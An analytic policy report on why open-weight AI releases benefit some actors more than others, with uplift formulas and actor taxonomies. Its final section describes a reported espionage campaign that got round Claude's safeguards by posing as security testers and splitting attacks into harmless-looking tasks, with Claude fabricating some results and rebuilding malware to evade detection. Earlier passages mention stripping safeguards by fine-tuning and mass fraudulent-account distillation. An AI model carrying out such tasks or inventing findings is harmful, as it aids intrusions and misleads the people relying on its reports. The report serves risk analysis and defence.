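# Why an open-weight AI release helps some actors far more than others

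## What a release changes, and how actors are told apart

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama 2, DeepSeek's V3.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. People often call these models "open source", although most of their developers don't release the training data or code. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and the public uses it through a website or a programming interface.

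AI policy experts have long disagreed about whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. Supporters point to competition, privacy and independent research, while opponents point to misuse that nobody can stop after the release. A release helps some actors far more than others, though both sides often discuss it as if it had a single effect. A laboratory that has already trained an equally good model gains almost nothing. A hospital, small firm or criminal group that could never have trained its own may gain a great deal, if it can use the model to get a real result. This step, called conversion, takes hardware, skill, data, people and sometimes physical materials, and actors differ in all of these.

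### What a developer publishes

A model's weights are the numbers that determine which output it produces for a given input. The developer sets them through training, which involves running examples through the model, up to trillions of fragments of text for a language model, and adjusting the numbers along the way. Training runs on specialised chips, and the amount of computation used is called training compute. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 series cost around $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips at a cloud company's price of $1.80 an hour at the time. Leading models cost more, and a 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) cited an estimate that their training costs were doubling about every ten months.

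Running a finished model (inference) also takes chips, but users pay for it query by query and can do it on their own machines or rented cloud hardware. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples, lies between training from scratch and inference, and needs far less money, skill and computing power than training from scratch. People can use it to teach a model a language that the developer neglected, or to remove refusals and other default safeguards that the developer trained into the weights.

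With hosted access, the model runs on the provider's servers, and the provider can monitor queries, refuse some of them and cut off accounts. Users find phrasings that get around these controls, and where a provider sells fine-tuning as a service, customers have used it to remove protections from closed models too. Still, a provider that notices abuse can act on it, while the publisher of a downloaded model generally will not notice it.

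Nobody can take published weights back. A developer can have them removed from a distribution site such as Hugging Face, but everyone who has already downloaded them still has a copy and can pass it on. In 2023 the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Limiting downloads to approved users is also a weak barrier. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model, and by March 2023 the weights were circulating online. The NTIA did identify a partial means of control, since very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent legal demands to take them down.

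Export controls on training chips don't stop a foreign laboratory from obtaining a model whose weights are published. The controls work by making a training run slower, more expensive or impossible, but somebody else has already completed and paid for the run that produced those weights. Chip controls can still limit how many copies a country's firms run and how much fine-tuning they do, since both take hardware. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) reaches a similar view of such tools in general. It concludes that they can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently, and that in the long run it matters more to control whatever turns a model into harm.

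### From marginal risk to counterfactual uplift

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk as the risk that open models add to society beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already pose. This is now the standard way to judge a release against what people could do without it. In their example, a language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. Two researchers looking at the same answer may therefore reach opposite conclusions about its danger if neither has stated a baseline.

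They turned the definition into six steps. An analyst names the threat, including the likely actors and their resources; describes the risk that exists without open models; describes the existing defences; looks for evidence of added risk; asks how easily new defences could counter that added risk; and states the remaining assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could fine-tune open image models on a particular person and run them on a laptop. Both judgements were about the models of early 2024, but the method is still useful.

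The NTIA, which had to report on open weights under a presidential order of 2023, adopted the same idea later in 2024 and made it stricter. It counted a risk or a benefit as marginal only if it met all three of these conditions:

- it is greater with widely available weights than with closed weights;
- it is greater for powerful general-purpose models than for smaller models or for technology other than AI;
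- it goes beyond what already published open models bring about.

The last condition matters most in arguments over a particular release, because it includes earlier releases in the baseline. A developer can therefore defend an unsafe model by pointing to an equally unsafe one already in circulation. The NTIA anticipated this abuse and said that its definition did not make such a release wise. It also conceded that researchers mostly study models after publication, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive too late to withhold it.

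Marginal risk has since become a way to sort releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, bases the amount of pre-release testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. It calls for the most intensive evaluation and outside audit if the model exceeds them, standard protocols if it matches them, and lighter measures if it is well below them.

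That is workable for a testing budget, but it hides an assumption about people. It takes the best closed models as the thing everyone would otherwise have used. A would-be attacker whom a provider would refuse or ban does not have the closed frontier as an alternative, and neither does a ministry that may not send its files abroad. For them a model well below the frontier can still be a large step up. (The same authors warn, too, that small additions from one release after another can compound, a problem of shifting baselines that belongs with the question of whether a capability would have spread anyway.)

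Counterfactual uplift makes the comparison for a single actor rather than for society. It is what the actor can do with the release minus what it could have done over the same period without it; the next section gives the formula. What it could have done without the release depends on its substitutes, the other ways to get a comparable capability: training a model, stealing one, using a hosted one or downloading a rival's. The period matters because a substitute that arrives in three months reduces uplift, but by less than one available today. Uplift can serve good or bad ends. Marginal risk covers the harmful side, added up over all actors and offset by defenders' responses.

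Most disputes about open weights come down to which of two readings fits a release. On the pre-emption reading, a comparable model would soon have been public anyway, and the developer has only brought the date forward. If a rival was going to publish an equal model in four months, the release gives every user four months of early access, for good or harmful uses, and after that the world is much as it would have been. On the other reading, the release lastingly raises the capability floor, the level of AI capability available to anyone, whatever their resources or intentions. The difference persists because no equal model was on its way, or none that everyone could have obtained.

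On the day of publication the two readings look identical, because the floor rises in both. They differ only in what would have happened later without the release, which nobody observes. The same release can fit one reading for a well-connected firm and the other for a village clinic, so analysts need to sort the actors before working out the counterfactual.

### Six attributes of an actor

The most detailed scheme for telling actors apart is James Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). It describes an actor by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. Zhang drew the tiers from research on terrorism, biological weapons and cybersecurity, and based some of them on records of real plots. For the money tiers, he relied mainly on a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe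 between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million making sarin.

His worked example is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who acts alone, has access to a shared university laboratory and has pursued the plan for several months.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The graduate researcher |
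|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Types prompts into existing interfaces | Redefines what the field thinks possible | Tier 2 of 5: deploys and controls a model |
| Prior domain knowledge | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery | Tier 3 of 5: some specific expertise, can plan an approach |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster | Institution of 100 or more people | Tier 1 of 5: alone |
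| Operational infrastructure (assets already at hand) | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | Tier 2 of 4: institutional access to a laboratory |
| Financial capacity (what the actor could still buy) | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Tier 1 of 5: under $1,000 |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more | Tier 4 of 5: one to six months |

Zhang thinks this profile is useful because it is uneven. This person already knows the biology, so a model adds little by supplying facts. It might help more with planning and troubleshooting, since the person knows roughly what to do but keeps running into practical obstacles. His other example, a five-person criminal group with at least $50,000 and about a week, has the opposite profile: it is fairly good with AI but knows little about its targets. Calling both "moderately capable" would hide the different ways a model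 could help them.

Zhang's example places the researcher in the second technical tier, for people who can run a model on equipment they control, but describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer chatbots, which is the first tier. The difference is slight for a hosted model. For an open-weight model, it determines whether the researcher can use the download at all or has to wait for somebody else to package it. The criminal group has the same problem one tier up. If Zhang can be off by a tier in his own scheme, other users will be too, and he built it from published literature rather than by testing it with evaluators.

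The scheme's six attributes have 29 tiers in total, which yield 12,500 possible profiles. That is more than anyone will test, so evaluators would have to choose a handful and defend the choice. Zhang designed the scheme to describe people who intend harm with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber means. But little in the six attributes depends on malice, so they could also describe a provincial hospital, which has some staff who can run a model, some equipment, a budget and a deadline.

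### Coarser scales

RAND, the US research organisation, published a simpler scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect closed models from theft. The scale combines funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure into five tiers, each including the capacities of the tiers below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions.

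| Tier | People | Time | Budget per operation | Who typically fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
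| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few highest priorities of the most capable states |

RAND's single ladder is easy to use, and RAND was open about what it leaves out. The graduate researcher, for example, ranks on the first rung by money and the third by patience, and no rung accounts for knowledge of microbiology or access to a laboratory. For this report's purposes, the ladder is a good measure of whether an actor could steal a closed model instead of using an open one. Actors near the top may be able to, so they have less need of an open release.

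Tse and colleagues sort actors by what they can do to the weights. Ordinary users leave the weights unchanged and use ready-made software and published tricks for getting round refusals. Skilled developers fine-tune with public tools on a single server. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build it into larger systems. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

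These four groups affect one another, and the document emphasizes that interaction more than the groups themselves. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the altered copy, which ordinary users can then download without needing the team's skill. An ordinary user's uplift therefore depends partly on what more capable actors choose to share, which neither Zhang's profile nor RAND's ladder captures. This is in some tension with the document's other claim that the largest open models are mainly open to misuse by well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes so much hardware and expertise. The two claims can both hold if they apply to models of different sizes, since anyone with a decent computer can use an altered copy of a small model but far fewer people can use one of a giant model.

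### Whom the developers have in mind

Most large AI companies publish safety policies that tie precautions to what a model could help someone do. Zhang collected every description of that person or group from the policies of the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026, and the descriptions have little in common. For chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI wrote of "novice" actors with a basic technical background, Amazon of a person who is not a subject-matter expert, and Microsoft of actors ranging from someone with a general science education to a specialist with a doctorate. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind named "well-resourced state actors". Magic, a small coding company, gave the most exact description, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an actor in either field.

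Zhang observed that big publishers of open weights, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly not said in public which actors worried them. These developers have the most at stake because they cannot correct a release afterwards. Their testing also looks thin. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four kinds of evaluation suited to open release. One family met all four, and most met none. Z.AI, which also publishes open weights, took a step toward specifying the actors of concern by taking part in the 2026 framework, which distinguishes four actor types.

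Zhang's quotations record the wording of April 2026, some of which has since changed. He quoted version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, and *Published company policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows three later versions. In the latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons still refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds". The threshold for novel weapons now refers to "a well-resourced team", where Zhang quoted "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. Other companies may have changed their wording too. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind,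 Meta and xAI, along with Anthropic, as having published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

An uplift figure is hard to interpret without knowing whose uplift was measured. Researchers usually measure uplift by giving one group a model and a similar group only ordinary tools, then comparing the results. If the participants are second-year undergraduates, the gap mostly reflects how well the model fills in missing knowledge. Zhang's graduate researcher already has that knowledge, so the same figure could overstate how much the model helps such a person, or understate it if the model's main strength is planning. Two laboratories can each report a number for "biological uplift" and still be "measuring a delta against a different zero", as Zhang puts it, if their participants started with different abilities.

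The same problem affects small choices in test design. An evaluator may count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five attempts, or once in a hundred. A hundred attempts are feasible for a patient attacker with money but not for an impulsive one, so the choice assumes a particular kind of actor, even if no one states it. Zhang argues that a shared scheme would not force evaluators to adopt the same threat model, as some might object. They could still disagree about whom to fear, as long as readers can see that they disagree.

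Measuring what a release adds for an actor also requires knowing which other models the actor could have used, and none of the three schemes has a field for this. Anthropic does specify a baseline in its threshold for novel weapons, which uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 for comparison. The fixed year keeps the test consistent over time, but a model can cross the threshold while adding nothing for a team that could have downloaded an equally capable one the week before.

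## Calculating what a release adds for each actor

An actor's uplift depends on how long it would have gone without a comparable model if the developer had kept the weights private, which nobody can observe. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats that wait as random and gives each kind of actor its own average. The paper compares ways of releasing a dual-use model, one that helps both attackers and defenders, and one short formula is enough to calculate each actor's gain.

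### From a waiting time to a gain

The substitution rate, written λ (lambda), is how quickly an actor is likely to find an adequate substitute. If the rate is 0.7 per year, an actor still searching has roughly a 5.8% chance of succeeding in the next month (0.7 divided by 12). Commey assumes that the rate never changes, so an actor that has searched for two years without success is no closer to finding a substitute than one that started yesterday. Calculating the gain takes four steps.

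1. The chance of failing in any one month is about 94.2%. The chance of failing twelve months in a row is 0.942 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 0.49.
2. Months are an arbitrary unit. With weeks, days and ever shorter slices, the answer settles at e^(−0.7), or 0.497, where e is the constant 2.718. In general, the chance of still lacking a substitute after t years is e^(−λt).
3. Let q be how useful the model is to the actor. Without the release, the actor has a substitute by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt), so its expected capability is q × (1 − e^(−λt)). With the release, it is simply q.
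4. Subtracting one from the other leaves q × e^(−λt).

So a release adds the model's usefulness to the actor, q, multiplied by the chance that the actor would otherwise still have been without one. Usefulness depends on the actor's conversion. If nobody in a group can run the model, q is close to zero, and so is the gain, however long the group would have waited.

The result is an average, so a gain of 0.50 means that out of a hundred such actors, about fifty would have found a substitute by then anyway, and the other fifty get the whole capability from the release. Average waits can also mislead, because a few very long searches pull the mean up. NIST's *Exponential*, a page from the US standards institute's handbook on how long components last, gives the mean wait as 1/λ and the median as 0.693/λ. At a rate of 0.7 per year, the mean is about 17 months, but half the actors have found a substitute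 after 12.

Most actors have several possible substitutes. Suppose a firm could train its own model (rate 0.1), get a suitable hosted service approved by its lawyers (0.2) or download a rival's weights (0.4). If the routes are independent, the chance that all three have failed after a year is e^(−0.1) × e^(−0.2) × e^(−0.4) = e^(−0.7), or about 0.50, so the separate rates add up to one overall rate. If rivals stopped publishing weights, the firm's overall rate would fall to 0.3, and its gain from the release after a year would rise from 0.50 to 0.74. Adding the rates assumes that work on one route doesn't slow the others, which is doubtful for a firm with only three engineers.

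### Four actors over one year

The table applies the formula to four actors with invented rates. All four find the model equally useful (q = 1), so only their access to substitutes differs. The last column shows how much of the year each actor can expect to have the model but would otherwise have had nothing comparable.

| Actor | Substitution rate (per year) | Expected wait | Added after one year | Extra months of use in that year |
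|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that already has the capability | Not applicable | None | 0 | 0 |
| Large technology company | 2 | 6 months | 0.135 | 5.2 |
| Mid-sized firm | 0.7 | 17 months | 0.50 | 8.6 |
| Small group | 0.1 | 10 years | 0.90 | 11.4 |

With the same file and the same ability to use it, the small group gains almost seven times as much as the large company at the one-year mark, but only about twice as much in extra months of use. The ratios differ because the formula describes a single date, by which the company would probably have caught up without the release. The release still gives the company the model about five months early on average, which is long enough to launch a product or break into a network, and neither is undone when others catch up. An analyst who cares about events during the year needs the last column, and one who cares about where actors end up needs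 the column before it.

A longer horizon separates the actors further. After five years, the release adds almost nothing for the company and 0.03 for the mid-sized firm, but still 0.61 for the small group. This looks like pre-emption for the company and the mid-sized firm, and like a lasting rise in the capability floor for the small group.

The small group's ten-year wait is the least realistic number in the table, because rivals would have to publish very little for it to hold. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In a separate comparison, it found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier, though small models may perform worse in real use than on benchmarks. A rate of 0.1 suits a group seeking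 a capability that no rival is about to publish, or one found only in models too large for the group's hardware.

### When withholding favours the adversary

Developers usually withhold weights to keep them from dangerous people. Commey's main result, called access inversion, shows when this backfires. It compares sophisticated adversaries, such as a state's hacking units, with distributed defenders, such as the many firms and volunteers who maintain software. Withholding gives the adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than the defenders do.

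Commey's first proposition counts access over all future time, giving later access less weight through a discount rate ρ (rho), as economists do with money. The weighted time an actor can expect to spend without a substitute is 1/(ρ + λ), so a higher λ always means a smaller loss. With the paper's illustrative values (ρ = 0.35, λ = 0.70 for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries), withholding the model deprives defenders of the equivalent of 0.95 years of access and adversaries of 0.77. Other values would change the size of the gap, but the group slower to find a substitute loses more at any discount rate.

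The second proposition states that, at a fixed date, a release adds more for the group that finds substitutes more slowly, provided the model is equally useful to both groups. With the same rates, after a year of withholding, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, a lead of 11 percentage points. A release would add 0.39 for the adversary and 0.50 for the defender. The difference is again 0.11 because the release removes exactly the lead that withholding would have produced. If the two search separately at these rates, the slower defender still finds a substitute first about 42% of the time.

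Neither proposition shows that a release is wise. Both leave out opportunistic attackers, who would not search for a substitute but will use what is freely available. They also leave out how much harm or protection each unit of capability produces. Commey weighs these factors separately and gives two counterexamples to the idea that release naturally helps the weaker side.

In the first case, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and the adversary at 0.2, with equal usefulness and a horizon of one year. A release adds 0.819 for the adversary and 0.223 for the defender, so the adversary gains nearly four times as much. This could easily happen where a security company can buy hosted access to a similar closed model within days but an attacker would be banned.

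In the second counterexample, the adversary still finds alternatives faster, at a rate of 2 per year against the defender's 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to the adversary. After one year, the release adds 5 × e^(−2), or 0.677, for the adversary and e^(−0.5), or 0.607, for the defender. The adversary gains more at that point only if the model is more than e^(1.5), or about 4.5, times as useful to it as to the defender. Over longer horizons, a ratio of five is not enough. After two years, the release adds 0.09 for the adversary and 0.37 for the defender, because the adversary would almost certainly have found an alternative by then.

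The choice of horizon matters even with the paper's own baseline. Commey's baseline sets usefulness at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, a much smaller difference. With the baseline rates, a release adds slightly more for adversaries at six months (0.68 against 0.67) and more for defenders at a year (0.47 against 0.43), and the order changes at about seven months. Two reviewers who agree on every other input could therefore disagree about who gains more because one looks six months ahead and the other twelve.

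Access inversion never arises in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), which models a laboratory whose choice of release date determines what attackers and defenders of software can do. If the laboratory withholds its new model, both sides stay at the previous generation until the game ends. In Commey's terms, both substitution rates are zero, so withholding delays everyone equally and a release adds the full q for each side. This simplification is fair over a few weeks, but much less so over a year if rivals' open models are only months behind.

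### How far the assumptions hold

A constant rate fits badly when an actor is waiting for somebody else's product. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. An actor that is sure to get its substitute after a lag in that range has nothing three months after the closed model appears, and certainly has a substitute after eight months. A constant rate with the same average wait of five and a half months gives it a 42% chance of having one after three months, and an 11% chance of still having none after a year. The formula would therefore understate the gain from a release early on and overstate it later. The lag also changes. In AISI's internal tests of open models released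 between January and September 2025, it was six to ten months, so a rate estimated then would already have been too low by mid-2026.

Rates can also fall over time. CyberScoop reported on a 2017 RAND study of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. After one year, other people had independently found about 5.7% of a given stockpile. At a constant rate, they would have found 56% after fourteen years, but they found 40%, probably because people find the easy flaws first. The data ran from 2002 to 2016, and the rates have probably risen since. Landolt and colleagues write that AI agents can now rediscover the same flaw cheaply.

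A group of actors can behave like that stockpile. If half of a country's hospitals have a rate of 2 and half have a rate of 0.1, a release adds 0.52 on average after a year. Applying the formula to their average rate of 1.05 gives only 0.35. Using a single rate for "defenders" or "adversaries" therefore tends to understate what the group gains if some members are well connected and others are isolated.

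Changing rates are fairly easy to handle. NIST suggests approximating them by a series of constant rates, one for each week or month, so the exponent becomes the sum of each rate multiplied by its duration. However, changing rates weaken the access inversion result, because the side with the higher rate of gaining access may change over time. For example, an adversary may steal a model in the first month or not at all, while a defender waits nine months for procurement approval and is then certain to get the model. Withholding favours the adversary at first and the defender afterwards, so a single comparison of rates cannot describe both periods.

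The formula also counts an actor as having either an adequate substitute or nothing, so it can't represent a model that is good enough for only some of the work. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short, specific hacking tasks. On a simulated attack through a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did only as well as a model nearly seven months older. Whether it is an adequate substitute depends on which of these abilities an attacker needs. One fix is to count only the improvement over what an actor already has. If the small group in the table already had a model worth 0.6 to it, the release would add 0.4 × 0.90, or 0.36, after a year rather than 0.90. Commey's baseline model also simplifies what happens after the release, by treating everyone who can download the weights as able to use them at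 once. In an extension, Commey adds the time each group needs to get them working.

Neither proposition requires actors to succeed independently, because both compare averages, and one actor's average doesn't depend on when another succeeds. Suppose an attacker and a defender both have a rate of 0.7. If they search separately, there is a 25% chance that after a year the attacker has a model and the defender doesn't. If both are waiting for the same rival release, that chance is zero. In either case, a release adds 0.50 for each of them. A link between actors therefore changes how often an attacker will face a defender who has nothing comparable, but not how much each actor gains from a release.

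Actors are linked in several ways, and Commey lists some that the model leaves out: common shocks, competition for scarce inputs, coalitions and learning from one another. Tse and colleagues stress another link, which is that skilled teams pass altered copies on to ordinary users. Government policy can also change many rates at once. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Everyone who had counted on Moonshot's next model as a substitute would wait longer.

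Learning what a model can do helps some actors even when nobody publishes its weights. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traced how similar models followed OpenAI's GPT-3, a closed model released in 2020. It ranked publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the biggest factor speeding up its successors. DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power it needed, but was held back because it hadn't realised how useful such a model would be. OpenAI's announcement therefore sped up its best-equipped rivals, but did much less for people who lacked the computing power to act on it.

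### What it would take to measure the rates

Nobody has measured these rates. Commey calls the paper's values illustrative assumptions and lists six missing quantities. The first two are how long sophisticated actors need to get an adequate substitute by any route, and how much time and money different defenders need to get one they can legally use. The lags that AISI and Epoch AI report don't provide these figures because they compare release dates, and a model can be public for months before a particular hospital has permission to use it. Pre-release testing doesn't help much either, since most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with the existing alternatives, according to Tse and colleagues.

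Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind had a better model seven months after GPT-3's publication, and that Meta released the weights of an equally good one after 23 months. Meta had to approve each download, so anyone it would have refused waited longer. If we treat these two waits as averages, the rates are about 1.7 and 0.5 per year, and releasing GPT-3's weights in 2020 would have added 0.18 and 0.59 after a year. But a single wait is weak evidence of the average, since even an actor with an expected wait of ten years will occasionally find a substitute in seven months.

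Commey proposes that anyone reviewing a release should name the populations it affects, list each one's possible substitutes and estimate what the release adds by a stated date. Reviewers should also say what protection defenders could have in place, and when. To build up the evidence, Commey wants records of when each model was announced, when hosted access began, when its weights were published and when each kind of actor first put it to real use. Reviewers could then use separate rates for leaks, theft, independent development and foreign releases instead of a single guess.

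Rough estimates would be enough for some actors. If the small group's true rate were half or double the 0.1 in the table, its gain after a year would be 0.95 or 0.82, both large. The same errors would put the mid-sized firm's gain anywhere from 0.70 to 0.25 and the large company's from 0.37 to 0.02, so the large company could gain more than the mid-sized firm. The result is most sensitive to errors in the rate for actors whose expected wait is close to the horizon, so their substitutes most need careful study.

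## Why well-resourced actors gain little, and where they still gain

A frontier laboratory or a major state seldom has to wait for somebody else to publish a comparable model. It can train one, steal one, distill one by training on the answers of a rival's model, or use the rival's model through disguised accounts. Even if each route is slow, their rates add up, so an actor with all four open gains little from a release. The first three routes give the actor weights that it controls, while a disguised account gives it only access that the provider can monitor and cut off. Most of the cases where these actors still gain from a release come from that difference.

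### Training a model

The frontier laboratories already have their own models, which are usually more capable than open ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. An American frontier laboratory might learn something from studying GLM-5.2, but would gain little or no new ability from it.

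Everyone else needs many chips and engineers and a lot of data. Z.AI, also called Zhipu, trained an earlier model, GLM-5, on 28.5 trillion fragments of text, according to Particle News' *Zhipu releases open-source GLM-5 as OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distilling US models*. The published costs of such training runs can be too low. DeepSeek said training its V3 model cost $5.6 million. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, called that figure misleading because it omits the cost of data that they say DeepSeek extracted from American models.

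Well-funded developers can't always buy the chips they need, either. The Business Times reported in November that Z.AI had hoped to finish its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but that new US limits on overseas computing power could delay the launch until 2027. Even one of China's leading laboratories may therefore have to wait months for its own model.

### Stealing the weights

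A thief who copies a closed frontier model can run it on their own hardware with no provider watching, and the model is better than most open releases. Commey thinks a state agency, an organised criminal group or a well-funded competitor may be able to steal one. RAND's top two tiers of hacking operation, with budgets of up to $10 million and $1 billion each, give a rough idea of the cost. Those budgets are for hacking operations in general, so stealing a particular model could cost far less if an insider helps.

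The public evidence on model theft is thinner than for the other routes. The LLaMA leak of 2023 is a poor guide because Meta had already given the files to many approved users. An analyst who gives a state a high rate because it could steal a model should say that this judgment relies on the state's general hacking skill.

### Training on a rival's answers

To distil a stronger model, a developer writes many prompts that require one ability, such as fixing software, collects the stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It may also ask for the reasoning behind each answer, or have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model through false accounts and against the competitor's terms of use.

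Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of getting around this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies used resellers, who spread the traffic widely and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the US think tank SCSP, adds a later and larger accusation against Alibaba.

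| Company | Exchanges with Claude (at least) | Abilities it reportedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Reasoning for AI agents, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Reasoning for AI agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |

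These are Anthropic's own counts over different periods, as SCSP points out, so they can't be used to rank the companies by total distillation. Alibaba's campaign reportedly ran from 22 April to 5 June on almost 25,000 accounts, or about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could also send. A provider that looks at one account at a time would probably miss the campaign. Anthropic says it detects such campaigns by the repetition across accounts.

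In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused all four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, of using distillation as the core of their development rather than a supplement to it. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those two models in August and September 2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

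China's Ministry of Commerce called US distillation allegations groundless and distillation a common practice, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Moonshot has denied the charge and attributes its Kimi K3 model to its own innovations.

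The laboratories collected a lot of data, which is fairly clear, but how much it helped them is much less certain. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites two people who doubt that it explains their progress. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance, even though his employer has a strong interest in saying that it could. The researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate the effect, and that distillation is becoming less important as training methods change. However, a person familiar with Z.AI's plans told The Business Times that better defences against distillation were part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay. This is a single anonymous source, but such a delay is what we would expect if the data mattered.

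Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a shortcut for an actor that already has a laboratory. Training a large model this way still takes engineers and many chips, so Anthropic argues that export controls limit distillation. But university and military researchers with modest equipment have used distillation to train small specialised models.

### Using a rival's model under a false name

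This is the cheapest route, and it requires no training run. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to break into organisations. It described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

The human operators chose the targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software then split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave these to several copies of Claude. The copies mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person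 spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its reports. The campaign's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

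This group could have downloaded Chinese open-weight models in September 2025 and run them unobserved. It chose an American company's service, which suggests that it valued Claude's better performance above secrecy. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a second such case, an espionage operation that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The operators had Claude watch for security products that detected their malware and rebuild it until those products no longer did. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

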